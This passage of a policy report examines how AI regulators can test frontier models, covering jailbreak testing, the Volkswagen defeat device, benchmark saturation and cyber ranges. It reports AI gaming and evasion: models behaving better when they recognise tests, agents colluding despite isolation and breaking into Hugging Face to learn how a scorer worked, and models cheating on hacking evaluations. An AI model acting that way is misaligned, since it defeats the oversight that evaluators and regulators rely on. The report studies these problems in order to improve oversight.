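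The unnamed partner's result shows the same problem. The partner tried 30 known jailbreaks on the launch version of Fable's safeguards, and the model complied with none of the harmful single requests. AISI got answers to such requests from the same version within a few hours, using a jailbreak it had developed itself. The partner's test provided useful evidence that Fable resisted known attacks, but it did not show that Fable would resist a new one.

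New attacks can also make old results out of date. By January 2026, one of Anthropic's defences had survived more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). In February, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". Defenders can also catch up. By June, Trajectory Labs had spent about five days trying that method on safeguards like Fable's without finding a universal jailbreak.

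A failed attack is stronger evidence that safeguards work when the attackers had every advantage. If AISI could see the filters' feedback and still couldn't get past them in a month, a criminal without that feedback would probably struggle too. Anthropic expected Fable's filters only to "hold up for several days" against the best attackers. A regulator reading that nobody found a universal jailbreak should ask who tried, for how long, with what access and on which version of the safeguards. It doesn't need its own testers to ask these questions, but it can only learn whether better attackers would have succeeded by getting better attackers to try.

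## Testing when developer and model gain from looking safe

A test can also mislead because the product behaves differently during it. A developer may tune its product to a test it knows is coming, so that the product does better on the test than elsewhere. Or a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better during the test even though nobody at the company intended this. Both problems differ from the honest bias that affects self-reported results, and a regulator can't correct for either by rerunning the developer's test exactly as written.

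### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

The best-known case of a product tuned to a test comes from the car industry. Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that the model meets pollution limits. In the standard laboratory test, the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds, which every carmaker's engineers know.

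Volkswagen equipped certain diesel cars with software that detected this test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency's notice of violation, dated 18 September 2015, lists the clues the software used: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. A car on rollers, for instance, can run for many minutes without anyone turning the wheel. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Experts told Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* that such a device can cut a company's warranty costs, improve fuel economy and make a car more fun to drive.

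The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, suspected that European emissions tests were weaker than American ones. It asked West Virginia University to find out how European diesels built to American standards did on the road. Neither was looking for the fraud they exposed. The university's team asked for about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, who wrote that "serendipity played a major role".

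For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment was probably not at fault. ICCT's summary of the study adds that two of the cars were also tested at the California air regulator's laboratory in El Monte. These were the Volkswagens, and they passed the standard test.

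The researchers had found a large discrepancy but could not say what caused it. Over the following year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, according to the EPA's notice, and in December 2014 it recalled cars to update their software. California's engineers tested the updated cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found little improvement. They then devised their own laboratory test, which repeated one part of the standard driving pattern over and over, and emissions rose as the test went on. None of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. The agencies made clear that they would not certify the company's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the device.

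Both sides of the argument about in-house testing can use this case. Outsiders found the discrepancy for $69,000, while two agencies with laboratories had been passing the cars since the 2009 model year because they ran the test everyone knew. But regulators with laboratories could establish the cause. High emissions on the road might have come from a worn part or a steep hill, and somebody had to rule out each excuse as the company offered it. An agency without a laboratory could have hired the university again, but it would still have needed people who knew enough to doubt the company's answers and decide what to test next.

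Volkswagen's admission resulted from both the laboratories' evidence and the agencies' power to refuse certificates the company needed. An agency with the same evidence but without that power might have waited much longer. The agencies still needed technical judgement after the admission. In January 2016 California rejected the company's plan for repairing its 2-litre cars, and the EPA agreed, according to the EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*.

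Such software, known in law as a defeat device, is an extreme case. ICCT (2015) described a broader problem, in which carmakers used legal loopholes to meet the letter of the rules, and emissions on European roads did not fall as much as the official results did. Tuning an AI model to a public test is usually legal too. A developer that trains a model on questions much like those in a well-known benchmark has not necessarily broken any rule, and may not even consider it cheating.

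### When cheating stops paying

For deliberate cheating, simple arithmetic shows how much testing a regulator needs. Suppose that cheating is worth 50 million to a company and that the fine for it is 500 million. If the company cares only about money and knows the odds, cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught exceeds 10 percent, since

0.10 × 500 million = 50 million.

Suppose the regulator's test exposes a cheat only a quarter of the time. The regulator must then test 40 percent of products to give a cheat a 10 percent chance of being caught (0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10), though it could test fewer if its test exposed cheats more often.

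| Chance that one test exposes a cheat | Share of products to test |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 12.5% |

A test that works 80 percent of the time is therefore worth 3.2 times as much per use as one that works 25 percent of the time. This favours spending on skilled people rather than on a larger number of routine checks. The argument is even stronger for frontier models, because there are few of them and a regulator could test every one. Once it does, it can raise the odds further only by improving its tests or testing each model in several ways.

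The size of the fine matters as much. For a company with an annual turnover of €5 billion, the AI Office's maximum fine of 3 percent comes to €150 million. If cheating were worth €50 million to the company, the chance of being caught would have to exceed a third to deter it. A single test that caught cheating a quarter of the time would not be enough, even if the AI Office ran it on every model the company released.

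These sums leave out damage to the company's reputation, which would make cheating less attractive, and the difficulty of proving intent, which would make it more attractive. They also apply only when someone at the company chooses to cheat. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, and its developer doesn't know this, the developer has made no decision that a fine could deter. A penalty for unfounded safety claims might still give the developer a reason to look for the problem.

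### What researchers have measured about evaluation awareness

AISI's staff tested whether models playing research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). They measured evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test, and by asking models directly to tell tests from real use.

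To make the comparison fair, the team took records of AISI's own staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant. It had a model summarise the tasks, then ran the same tasks in a simulated workplace. Models shown one real record and one simulated record mostly did no better than chance at picking out the test, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But models picked out the tests more easily when the simulated tasks offered a chance to sabotage research, because those tasks looked suspicious even in a realistic enough simulation. Such tasks are hard to avoid, because officials most want to test dangerous situations that models rarely meet in ordinary work.

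Models released a few weeks apart differed in how often they mentioned that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 percent of cases without written reasoning beforehand and 36.3 percent with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 percent. Yet Opus 4.5 was slightly better at spotting the sabotage tests when asked, so a model that seldom mentions tests may still recognise them.

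That gap was wider in later results. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, covers four Claude models, including Mythos Preview. The institute ran 297 scenarios and found no case in which a model began to sabotage research unprompted. However, every model could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so AISI could not rule out that they had behaved well because they recognised a test.

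Developers also report that models suspect they are being tested. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of the records from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The rate was highest in scenarios related to losing control of a model, such as attempts to shut it down. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of tests and did not always state it. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 stated this awareness much more than earlier models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

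Awareness matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence that it often does is still thin. A made-up example shows what would follow if it did. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in 1 percent of real situations like those in a set of 297 scenarios, and that testers run each scenario once. If it behaves in the test as it does in use, the chance of seeing no bad case is about 5 percent:

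0.99^297 ≈ 0.05.

But if the model recognises 80 percent of the scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those, the rate that testers can observe falls to 0.2 percent. The chance of a clean result is then about 55 percent:

0.998^297 ≈ 0.55.

A clean result would have gone from strong to weak evidence, even though the testers would have run the same scenarios with the same care.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also leave a regulator with no result. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to report full results from scenarios designed to tempt Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail and other crimes, because the model showed so many signs of recognising them as tests. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. Withholding them was more honest than publishing a flattering score, but it left open how the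 model would behave in those situations.

A model can also mistake reality for a test, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in AISI's hacking incident. Testers who make tests more realistic therefore have to consider what a model will do if it makes this mistake.

### Agents that studied their own scoring

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a hacking evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the break-in for METR and Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and much less to steal the answers.

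Many of these agents had received tasks that a mistake in the benchmark had made impossible to complete as written, and they looked instead for a way to get a passing score. Based on the published paper about the benchmark, they believed the scorer would check how they had solved each task, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not built that check.

Unlike at Volkswagen, nobody wrote software to defeat the test. The attention to scoring presumably came from training, in which developers reward models for good scores. OpenAI now tracks this tendency in released models and calls it "metagaming". A model that metagames reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, as well as about the task. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

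Smaller attempts to cheat are common. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the same month, reports that every model the institute checked sometimes broke the rules of its hacking tests. More capable models did not consistently break them more often. Asking the models afterwards was unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. CAISI also found successful cheating when it searched its own old records. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that at least 0.3 percent of records on the public Cybench tasks, and at least 4.8 percent on an internal set, contained a success due to cheating.

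This sort of cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. On a test for dangerous abilities, it would raise a false alarm, whereas evaluation awareness is more likely to hide a danger. Testers have to read the records to catch either one. AISI says its staff manually review the records behind all its published capability results.

### Four measures and who can carry them out

A regulator can make tests harder to prepare for or recognise, and can look for evidence outside the test.

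| Measure | What it mainly guards against | Can a regulator without testers do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tests secret | A product tuned to known questions | Yes, if a contractor writes and guards them |
| Vary the tests | Tuning, and models that recognise familiar scenarios | Only with close outside help |
| Test the released product as well as the one submitted | A special version for the regulator, or later changes | Largely, by paying others to do it |
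| Compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use | Tuning and evaluation awareness | Partly, with the company's data and good statisticians |

Keeping test questions secret prevents a company from training its model on them, but the model may still recognise an unfamiliar test because the situation seems contrived. AISI's comparison with its staff's real work suggests that realism makes tests harder to recognise, although realism did not make the sabotage scenarios pass for ordinary work.

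Varying the test conditions would have caught Volkswagen much earlier. After the case became public, the EPA told carmakers that it would add evaluations to its confirmatory tests to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Recent tests of GPT-6 Astra also show why one set of conditions is not enough. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Later that month, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns everyday coding and the second a much narrower situation. An official who had seen only the first would have been more reassured than the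 evidence justified.

Of the four measures, varying the tests is the strongest reason to have in-house staff. Testers often learn which variation is useful only after they see a strange result, as California's engineers did when the updated cars still polluted. A contractor can also follow up such a result, but only if its contract allows unplanned work and someone at the agency notices that the result is strange.

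Testing the released product is easier to delegate, because anyone can buy access to it, just as the university's researchers could get a Volkswagen. It still takes care. When independent testers tried Claude Fable 5, its safeguards sometimes intervened. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered instead, while in the interface that most testers used, the request failed. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered. A regulator can use results for the model alone, which show what it can do, as well as results for the product with its safeguards, which show what a customer gets.

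The measure also misses models that a company uses only internally. The model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so tests of products on sale would not have covered it.

### Comparing tests with real use

For cars, comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in use required a portable instrument and a long drive. OpenAI has tried a similar comparison for chatbots before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. They used the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies as forecasts, which they checked against real use after release. Because the conversations were real, the models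 showed signs of treating them as tests about as rarely as they do in ordinary use.

The forecasts were useful but rough. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts, on the kinds of misbehaviour where the two could be compared. Its forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the true rate. Its worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on using web search as a calculator, which it forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4 overall, the method did no better than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model.

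These conversations are private, so a regulator does not have them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of three or four, which is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. The errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour linked to agents. Agents worry officials most, and no public record of their work is comparable to WildChat.

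A regulator with the power to demand information could require a developer to file its forecasts of how often a model will misbehave before release, and the actual rates a few months after. The regulator wouldn't need its own testers for this, but the developer would choose the sample of conversations and the AI model that grades them. The regulator would therefore need staff who could check both choices and notice if the list of misbehaviours left out something important.

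### What secrecy costs

Scientists normally trust a test because others can examine it. If a regulator keeps its test questions secret, outsiders can't look for ambiguous wording, errors in the answer key or tasks that no model could complete. A company that fails such a test may also reasonably object that it has no way to challenge the result.

The benchmark behind the July incident offers reasons both to keep test details secret and to publish them. Agents used a paper its designers had published to work out how the scoring might operate. But the benchmark also contained impossible tasks, and outside researchers are more likely to find such faults if they can see the tasks.

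A regulator can limit the damage by publishing its methods, its results and a few sample questions, then releasing the remaining questions after it stops using them. Until then, it can show the full set to a few independent scientists who agree to keep it confidential. It should be more careful with scoring details, since an agent with access to them can pursue a high score at the expense of the task.

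An AI regulator may not need to keep much secret. Volkswagen was caught even though the pollution limit and the method for measuring emissions on the road were both public. Its software recognized laboratory tests by their pattern, and an ordinary drive did not match that pattern. An AI regulator could likewise publish the kinds of situation it tests and the standard it applies, and keep only the particular cases secret. It would need a steady supply of new cases, because it reveals one each time it shows a company exactly how its model failed.

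## Replacing tests that have worn out

Fresh cases keep a test useful for a while, but eventually a regulator needs a different test. Tests that designers expected to stay hard for years now saturate within months, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Saturation, when nearly every model scores close to the maximum, is the easiest problem to notice because it shows up in the scores, but a test can also wear out while its scores still look normal.

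### Four ways a test expires

Tests often saturate one part at a time. In September 2026, the security company Irregular ran its own hacking tests on GPT-6 Astra. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model had a perfect record on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94 and 85 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51 percent. The evasion tasks could therefore still measure progress. The other two groups could still show that a model had a dangerous ability, but not how much better the next model was.

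A test can also wear out because its questions get into training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. On a newer version that used only flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Part of the gap may exist because the older flaws were in the model's training data, but the new flaws may also have been harder, and the two scores aren't enough to tell how much each factor mattered. The newer version will wear out too, as descriptions of its flaws get into the training data of later models.

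A test can stay difficult and secret but still need replacing because officials have started to worry about a different danger. OpenAI now rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. An exercise with a planted weakness can't test for this, however hard the weakness is to find. In chemistry, FedScoop reported that most benchmarks used openly harmful requests until Scale wrote DualChem, which uses ambiguous ones.

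Finally, the product may change form. In September 2024, AISI shared lessons from testing models on hundreds of written questions. Such questions suited chatbots, but companies now sell agents that run commands and work for hours without help. An agent may be much more dangerous than its middling score on written questions suggests, so a test outdated in this way can wrongly reassure officials.

### From chat questions to simulated companies

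Since 2023, AISI has moved its hacking tests from questioning chatbots to capture-the-flag exercises and then to cyber ranges, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The capture-the-flag exercises have four levels of difficulty, and the expert level is meant for people with more than ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert exercise before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

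AISI had begun work on a replacement well before then. In a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that capture-the-flag exercises were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring a real intruder must avoid. The institute wanted ranges with realistic networks and defensive tools, and its analysis of the risks from AI shaped the designs. Ghanem gave the talk two months before any model solved an expert exercise, when the scores did not yet show a need to replace the exercises.

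One of the first ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack, up from 14 hours in its original paper. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

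In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. With ten times that budget, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. This failure was hard to interpret because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial equipment.

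In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck in the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's May results.

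Neither range was saturated yet, because the best model still failed often. But AISI had already written in April that ranges without defences would stop being hard enough to separate the strongest models. It planned new ones with active monitoring, software that detects intruders and a real-time response to attacks.

The old tests are still useful for weaker models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested two downloadable models on 70 of the institute's 96 exercises, omitting the rest so that the results could be compared with older ones. It also tested both models on The Last Ones, where the better one, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. Without its old tests, AISI would have had more trouble measuring how far these models trailed the leaders.

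### A new range that models solved at first use

After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike those of The Last Ones, did not deliberately leave a route for an attacker to find.

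The models had to take control of the company's research computers by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password. They started on a machine with access to the network but no login details for it. AISI gave them only the objective, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the attempts it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. AISI ran the models without their hacking safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

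AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said models had been expected to solve it the following year (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

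The success rate does not distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still do. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the next benchmarks need to measure how much effort or money an attack takes. Such measures can keep a test useful for longer, but it may not be much longer, since the cost fell by more than half between two models that OpenAI released about eleven weeks apart.

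Zero Energy has only some of the defences that AISI planned in April. Software on the machines blocks some attacks automatically, but no human or AI team watches for intruders or responds to them. The results therefore do not show whether a model could evade people who were looking for it. The network also has no cloud services, which most organisations now use, and a mistake in its router let the models pose as machines already inside. In the next version, AISI plans to test separately a start from outside the network and a start with a foothold inside, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

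A test's result can also depend on how the tester defines a hard target. In September, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December, AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and the router mistake helped the model. But an official checking whether OpenAI was right to rate the model Critical would have got opposite impressions from the two tests.

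### How long a test lasts

AISI also measures how quickly its exercises become too easy. It assigns each exercise the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and METR's results implied 4.2 months for software tasks.

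If the doubling time is steady, a test's life is easy to work out:

life = doubling time × log₂(longest exercise ÷ length that models can manage today).

Suppose the longest exercise in a test is eight times as long as models can manage today. Models will catch up after three doublings, which will take about 14 months if the length they can manage doubles every 4.7 months, and 24 months if it doubles every eight. Models keep improving while designers build the test, so the time spent building it shortens its useful life. Zero Energy took five months to build, and 20 months passed between the announcement of the partnership behind DualChem and the benchmark's release.

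| Doubling time | Life from the start of design | Left after 5 months of building | Left after 20 months of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | 19 months | 4 months |
| 4.7 months | 14 months | 9 months | None (expired 6 months earlier) |
| 4.2 months | 13 months | 8 months | None (expired 7 months earlier) |

Even these figures may be optimistic. AISI's longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. At 4.7 months per doubling, the exercises should have lasted about 26 months from Sonnet 4.5's release at the end of September 2025. By May 2026, less than eight months after that release, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest ones on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking when it came out, but for the formula to be right, the best model would already have had to manage exercises of about four hours.

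The doubling times are also uncertain. AISI has only six exercises of eight hours or more, and few experts have tried those under timed conditions. It caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens because without the cap models succeed so often that it can't calculate a length. The cap makes models easier to compare over time, but it understates what they can do.

Longer exercises take more work to prepare. An exercise eight times as long as AISI's longest would take each expert the institute timed on it 96 hours, or nearly two and a half working weeks.

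Tests in other fields have worn out at a similar pace. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5 percent when it launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version 14 months later, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, has lasted longer. The best score was 8 percent when Phan and colleagues (2025) published it, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools.

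Laws and formal standards take much longer than this to write. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. International standards also commonly take about three years. If the length of exercise that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in that time. Even voluntary guidance takes time. When NIST released a draft framework in August 2026 to help organisations build their own evaluations, it allowed about two months for public comments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

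A law that named a particular test would therefore probably be out of date by the time it took effect. Legislators can avoid this by giving an agency the power to test and letting it choose and change the tests, as the EU did. Governments can also move faster when they want to. American agencies had about two months to set up their classified process for measuring hacking ability, though they already employed people who knew the subject.

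### Buying tests instead

Because tests wear out so quickly, somebody has to keep making new ones. The government could employ a permanent team of test designers, which supporters of in-house testing often conclude it needs, but it could also buy or commission tests. Irregular released a new hacking benchmark in June 2026, and the companies Wiz and Vals AI have been developing others. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that his company could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cared about.

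AISI has relied on outsiders. In November 2024, it offered a bounty for new evaluations of dangerous abilities. In a quotation on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the institute thanks the American security company for "designing and building" its earlier ranges, and SpecterOps also helped to build Zero Energy. AISI decided what the new ranges should measure but paid a specialist firm to do much of the construction, so the British example does not show that a government must build its tests with its own staff.

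DualChem was slower, but the 20 months are not a fair measure of how long a contractor needs to write a test, because the two sides had a joint research agreement, not an order for a finished product, and first had to choose a subject. No model came close to a perfect score at release, so the benchmark could still measure improvement.

The government can also run the testing platform and let others bring their models to it. On 27 July, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which tests every participant's model on the same data with the same measures. The platform is isolated and the data is new to the models, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). This protects the questions from leaking into training. But participation is voluntary, and the first tasks involve image analysis rather than weapons or hacking. A secure platform could later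 run contractor-written tests of dangerous abilities, though officials would still have to decide which tests to order.

### Who notices and who specifies

A regulator without testers can notice saturation by reading published scores. Irregular published its own perfect results, and Slater said that Armadin had concluded by the last quarter of 2025 that public hacking benchmarks were "useless". Armadin sells a competing kind of test, so it stood to gain from this conclusion, but a regulator could check the scores. The regulator can check a suspected leak almost as easily, by paying a contractor to write new questions of similar difficulty and compare the results.

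The harder part is ordering the replacement early enough. If the length of exercise that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months and a new test takes five months to arrive, the regulator should order it when models can manage exercises about half as long as the longest in the current test. For a test whose longest exercise takes 12 hours, that is nearly six hours. If the new test takes 20 months to arrive, the regulator should order it when models can manage only about one-nineteenth of the 12 hours, or 38 minutes. A regulator that buys slowly therefore has to ask for money to replace a test that still looks far too hard.

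Test scores do not reveal changes in the danger or the product, so somebody has to follow what attackers are doing and what developers are about to sell. Intelligence agencies know a good deal about attackers, and private testers often know more about new products. Either could warn a regulator that its test was out of date. Advice from a company that sells tests needs some caution, because the company gains from calling the old test obsolete if it is paid for each new one, or from defending the old test if it is paid to maintain it.

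AISI's experience supports keeping some of this judgement in government. Its staff described the weaknesses of capture-the-flag exercises before models could solve the hardest ones, and called for defended ranges while the best model still failed The Last Ones in most attempts. Running these tests probably helped them see what was missing. But Ghanem's reasons were mostly about how real networks differ from exercises, and a network security expert could have given many of them without ever testing a model.

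A permanent team can still misjudge how long a test will last. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts of hacking ability this year, but it expected Zero Energy to last longer than it did. However, AISI had ordered a harder range early, so it had one to use on the Astra models. A government that started looking for a contractor when GPT-6 Astra came out in September would probably still have been waiting in December. A contractor with a long-term agreement could also have been ready if an official had told it in the spring what to build.

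Because tests wear out, regulators therefore have good reason to employ a few people who can specify new ones and to have builders under contract before they are needed. They have much less reason to employ the builders themselves. The specification matters because a harder test is not always the one officials need. A contractor asked only for something harder than The Last Ones could have planted another route and made it 60 steps long. Models might have taken longer to finish it, but officials would still not have learned whether the models could break into a network that nobody had deliberately weakened.

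## Keeping the testers' knowledge current

Someone who can specify a good test this year may specify a poor one in two years, because part of what testers know goes out of date as the models change. How much of it does affects whom a regulator should hire, how long they should stay, and whether it could rely on borrowed experts instead.

### What ages and what lasts

The July 2025 hacking tests showed that a larger token budget hardly helped, but that lesson was out of date within four months. Knowledge of how to prompt a model, which tools to give it and how its makers trained it can become outdated about as fast. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, told the House that 12 months equals three generations of frontier models.

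Other knowledge lasts much longer. A statistician knows that three successes in ten attempts leave the same wide range of uncertainty whichever model made the attempts. A network security specialist knows what real defenders watch for, a microbiologist knows which steps in growing a pathogen tend to go wrong, and a lawyer knows what evidence an agency needs before it can act. These subjects change too, but more slowly and mostly in public. Professional bodies also want officials to draw on these subjects. In August 2026 the Royal Statistical Society wrote to the British AI minister about the role of statistics in testing AI (*AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation*, 2026).

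A regulator needs both statistical knowledge and up-to-date knowledge of AI. A statistician who had ignored AI for three years would see that ten attempts were too few, but might accept a token budget that was far too small. Someone who had just left an AI developer might spot the inadequate budget but accept the ten attempts.

Government staff find it especially hard to keep up with training methods. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train the top models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Recruits from developers therefore have knowledge of training that starts to become outdated once they leave, and their new job does little to update it.

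### What job adverts show about ageing skills

The best-known measurements of ageing skills come from economics. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used about 22.7 million American job adverts from 2007 and 2019, which between them asked for some 15,000 different skills. For each occupation, they worked out what share of adverts asked for each skill in each year, took the size of the change, and added up the changes:

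skill change = Σ |share of adverts in 2019 − share in 2007|.

If half the adverts for an occupation asked for a certain program in 2007 and none did in 2019, that program would add 0.5 to the occupation's total. The average across occupations was about 3.0. Computer occupations scored 4.8, the highest of any professional group, and school teachers scored 1.6.

In 2019, 47 percent of adverts for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that had been rare or unknown in 2007. In computing and engineering, about 41 percent of adverts asked for a new skill, whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with 12 or more years' experience. In other occupations, the share was 29 percent for beginners and 24 percent for people with at least four years' experience. If testing is like other technical work, a regulator would be making a mistake by training only its junior staff.

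Earnings fit the same pattern. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 percent more than other graduates early in their careers, but only 33 percent more by age 50. Their jobs seem to explain this decline better than their degrees do. Among people with other degrees who worked in technical jobs, the advantage fell from nearly 40 percent to 20 percent within a decade, while it grew for computer science and engineering graduates who worked outside technical jobs.

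Deming and Noray explain the pattern as a race between learning and obsolescence. In their model, what a worker earns in year *t* is proportional to

(H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − d)^(t − 1),

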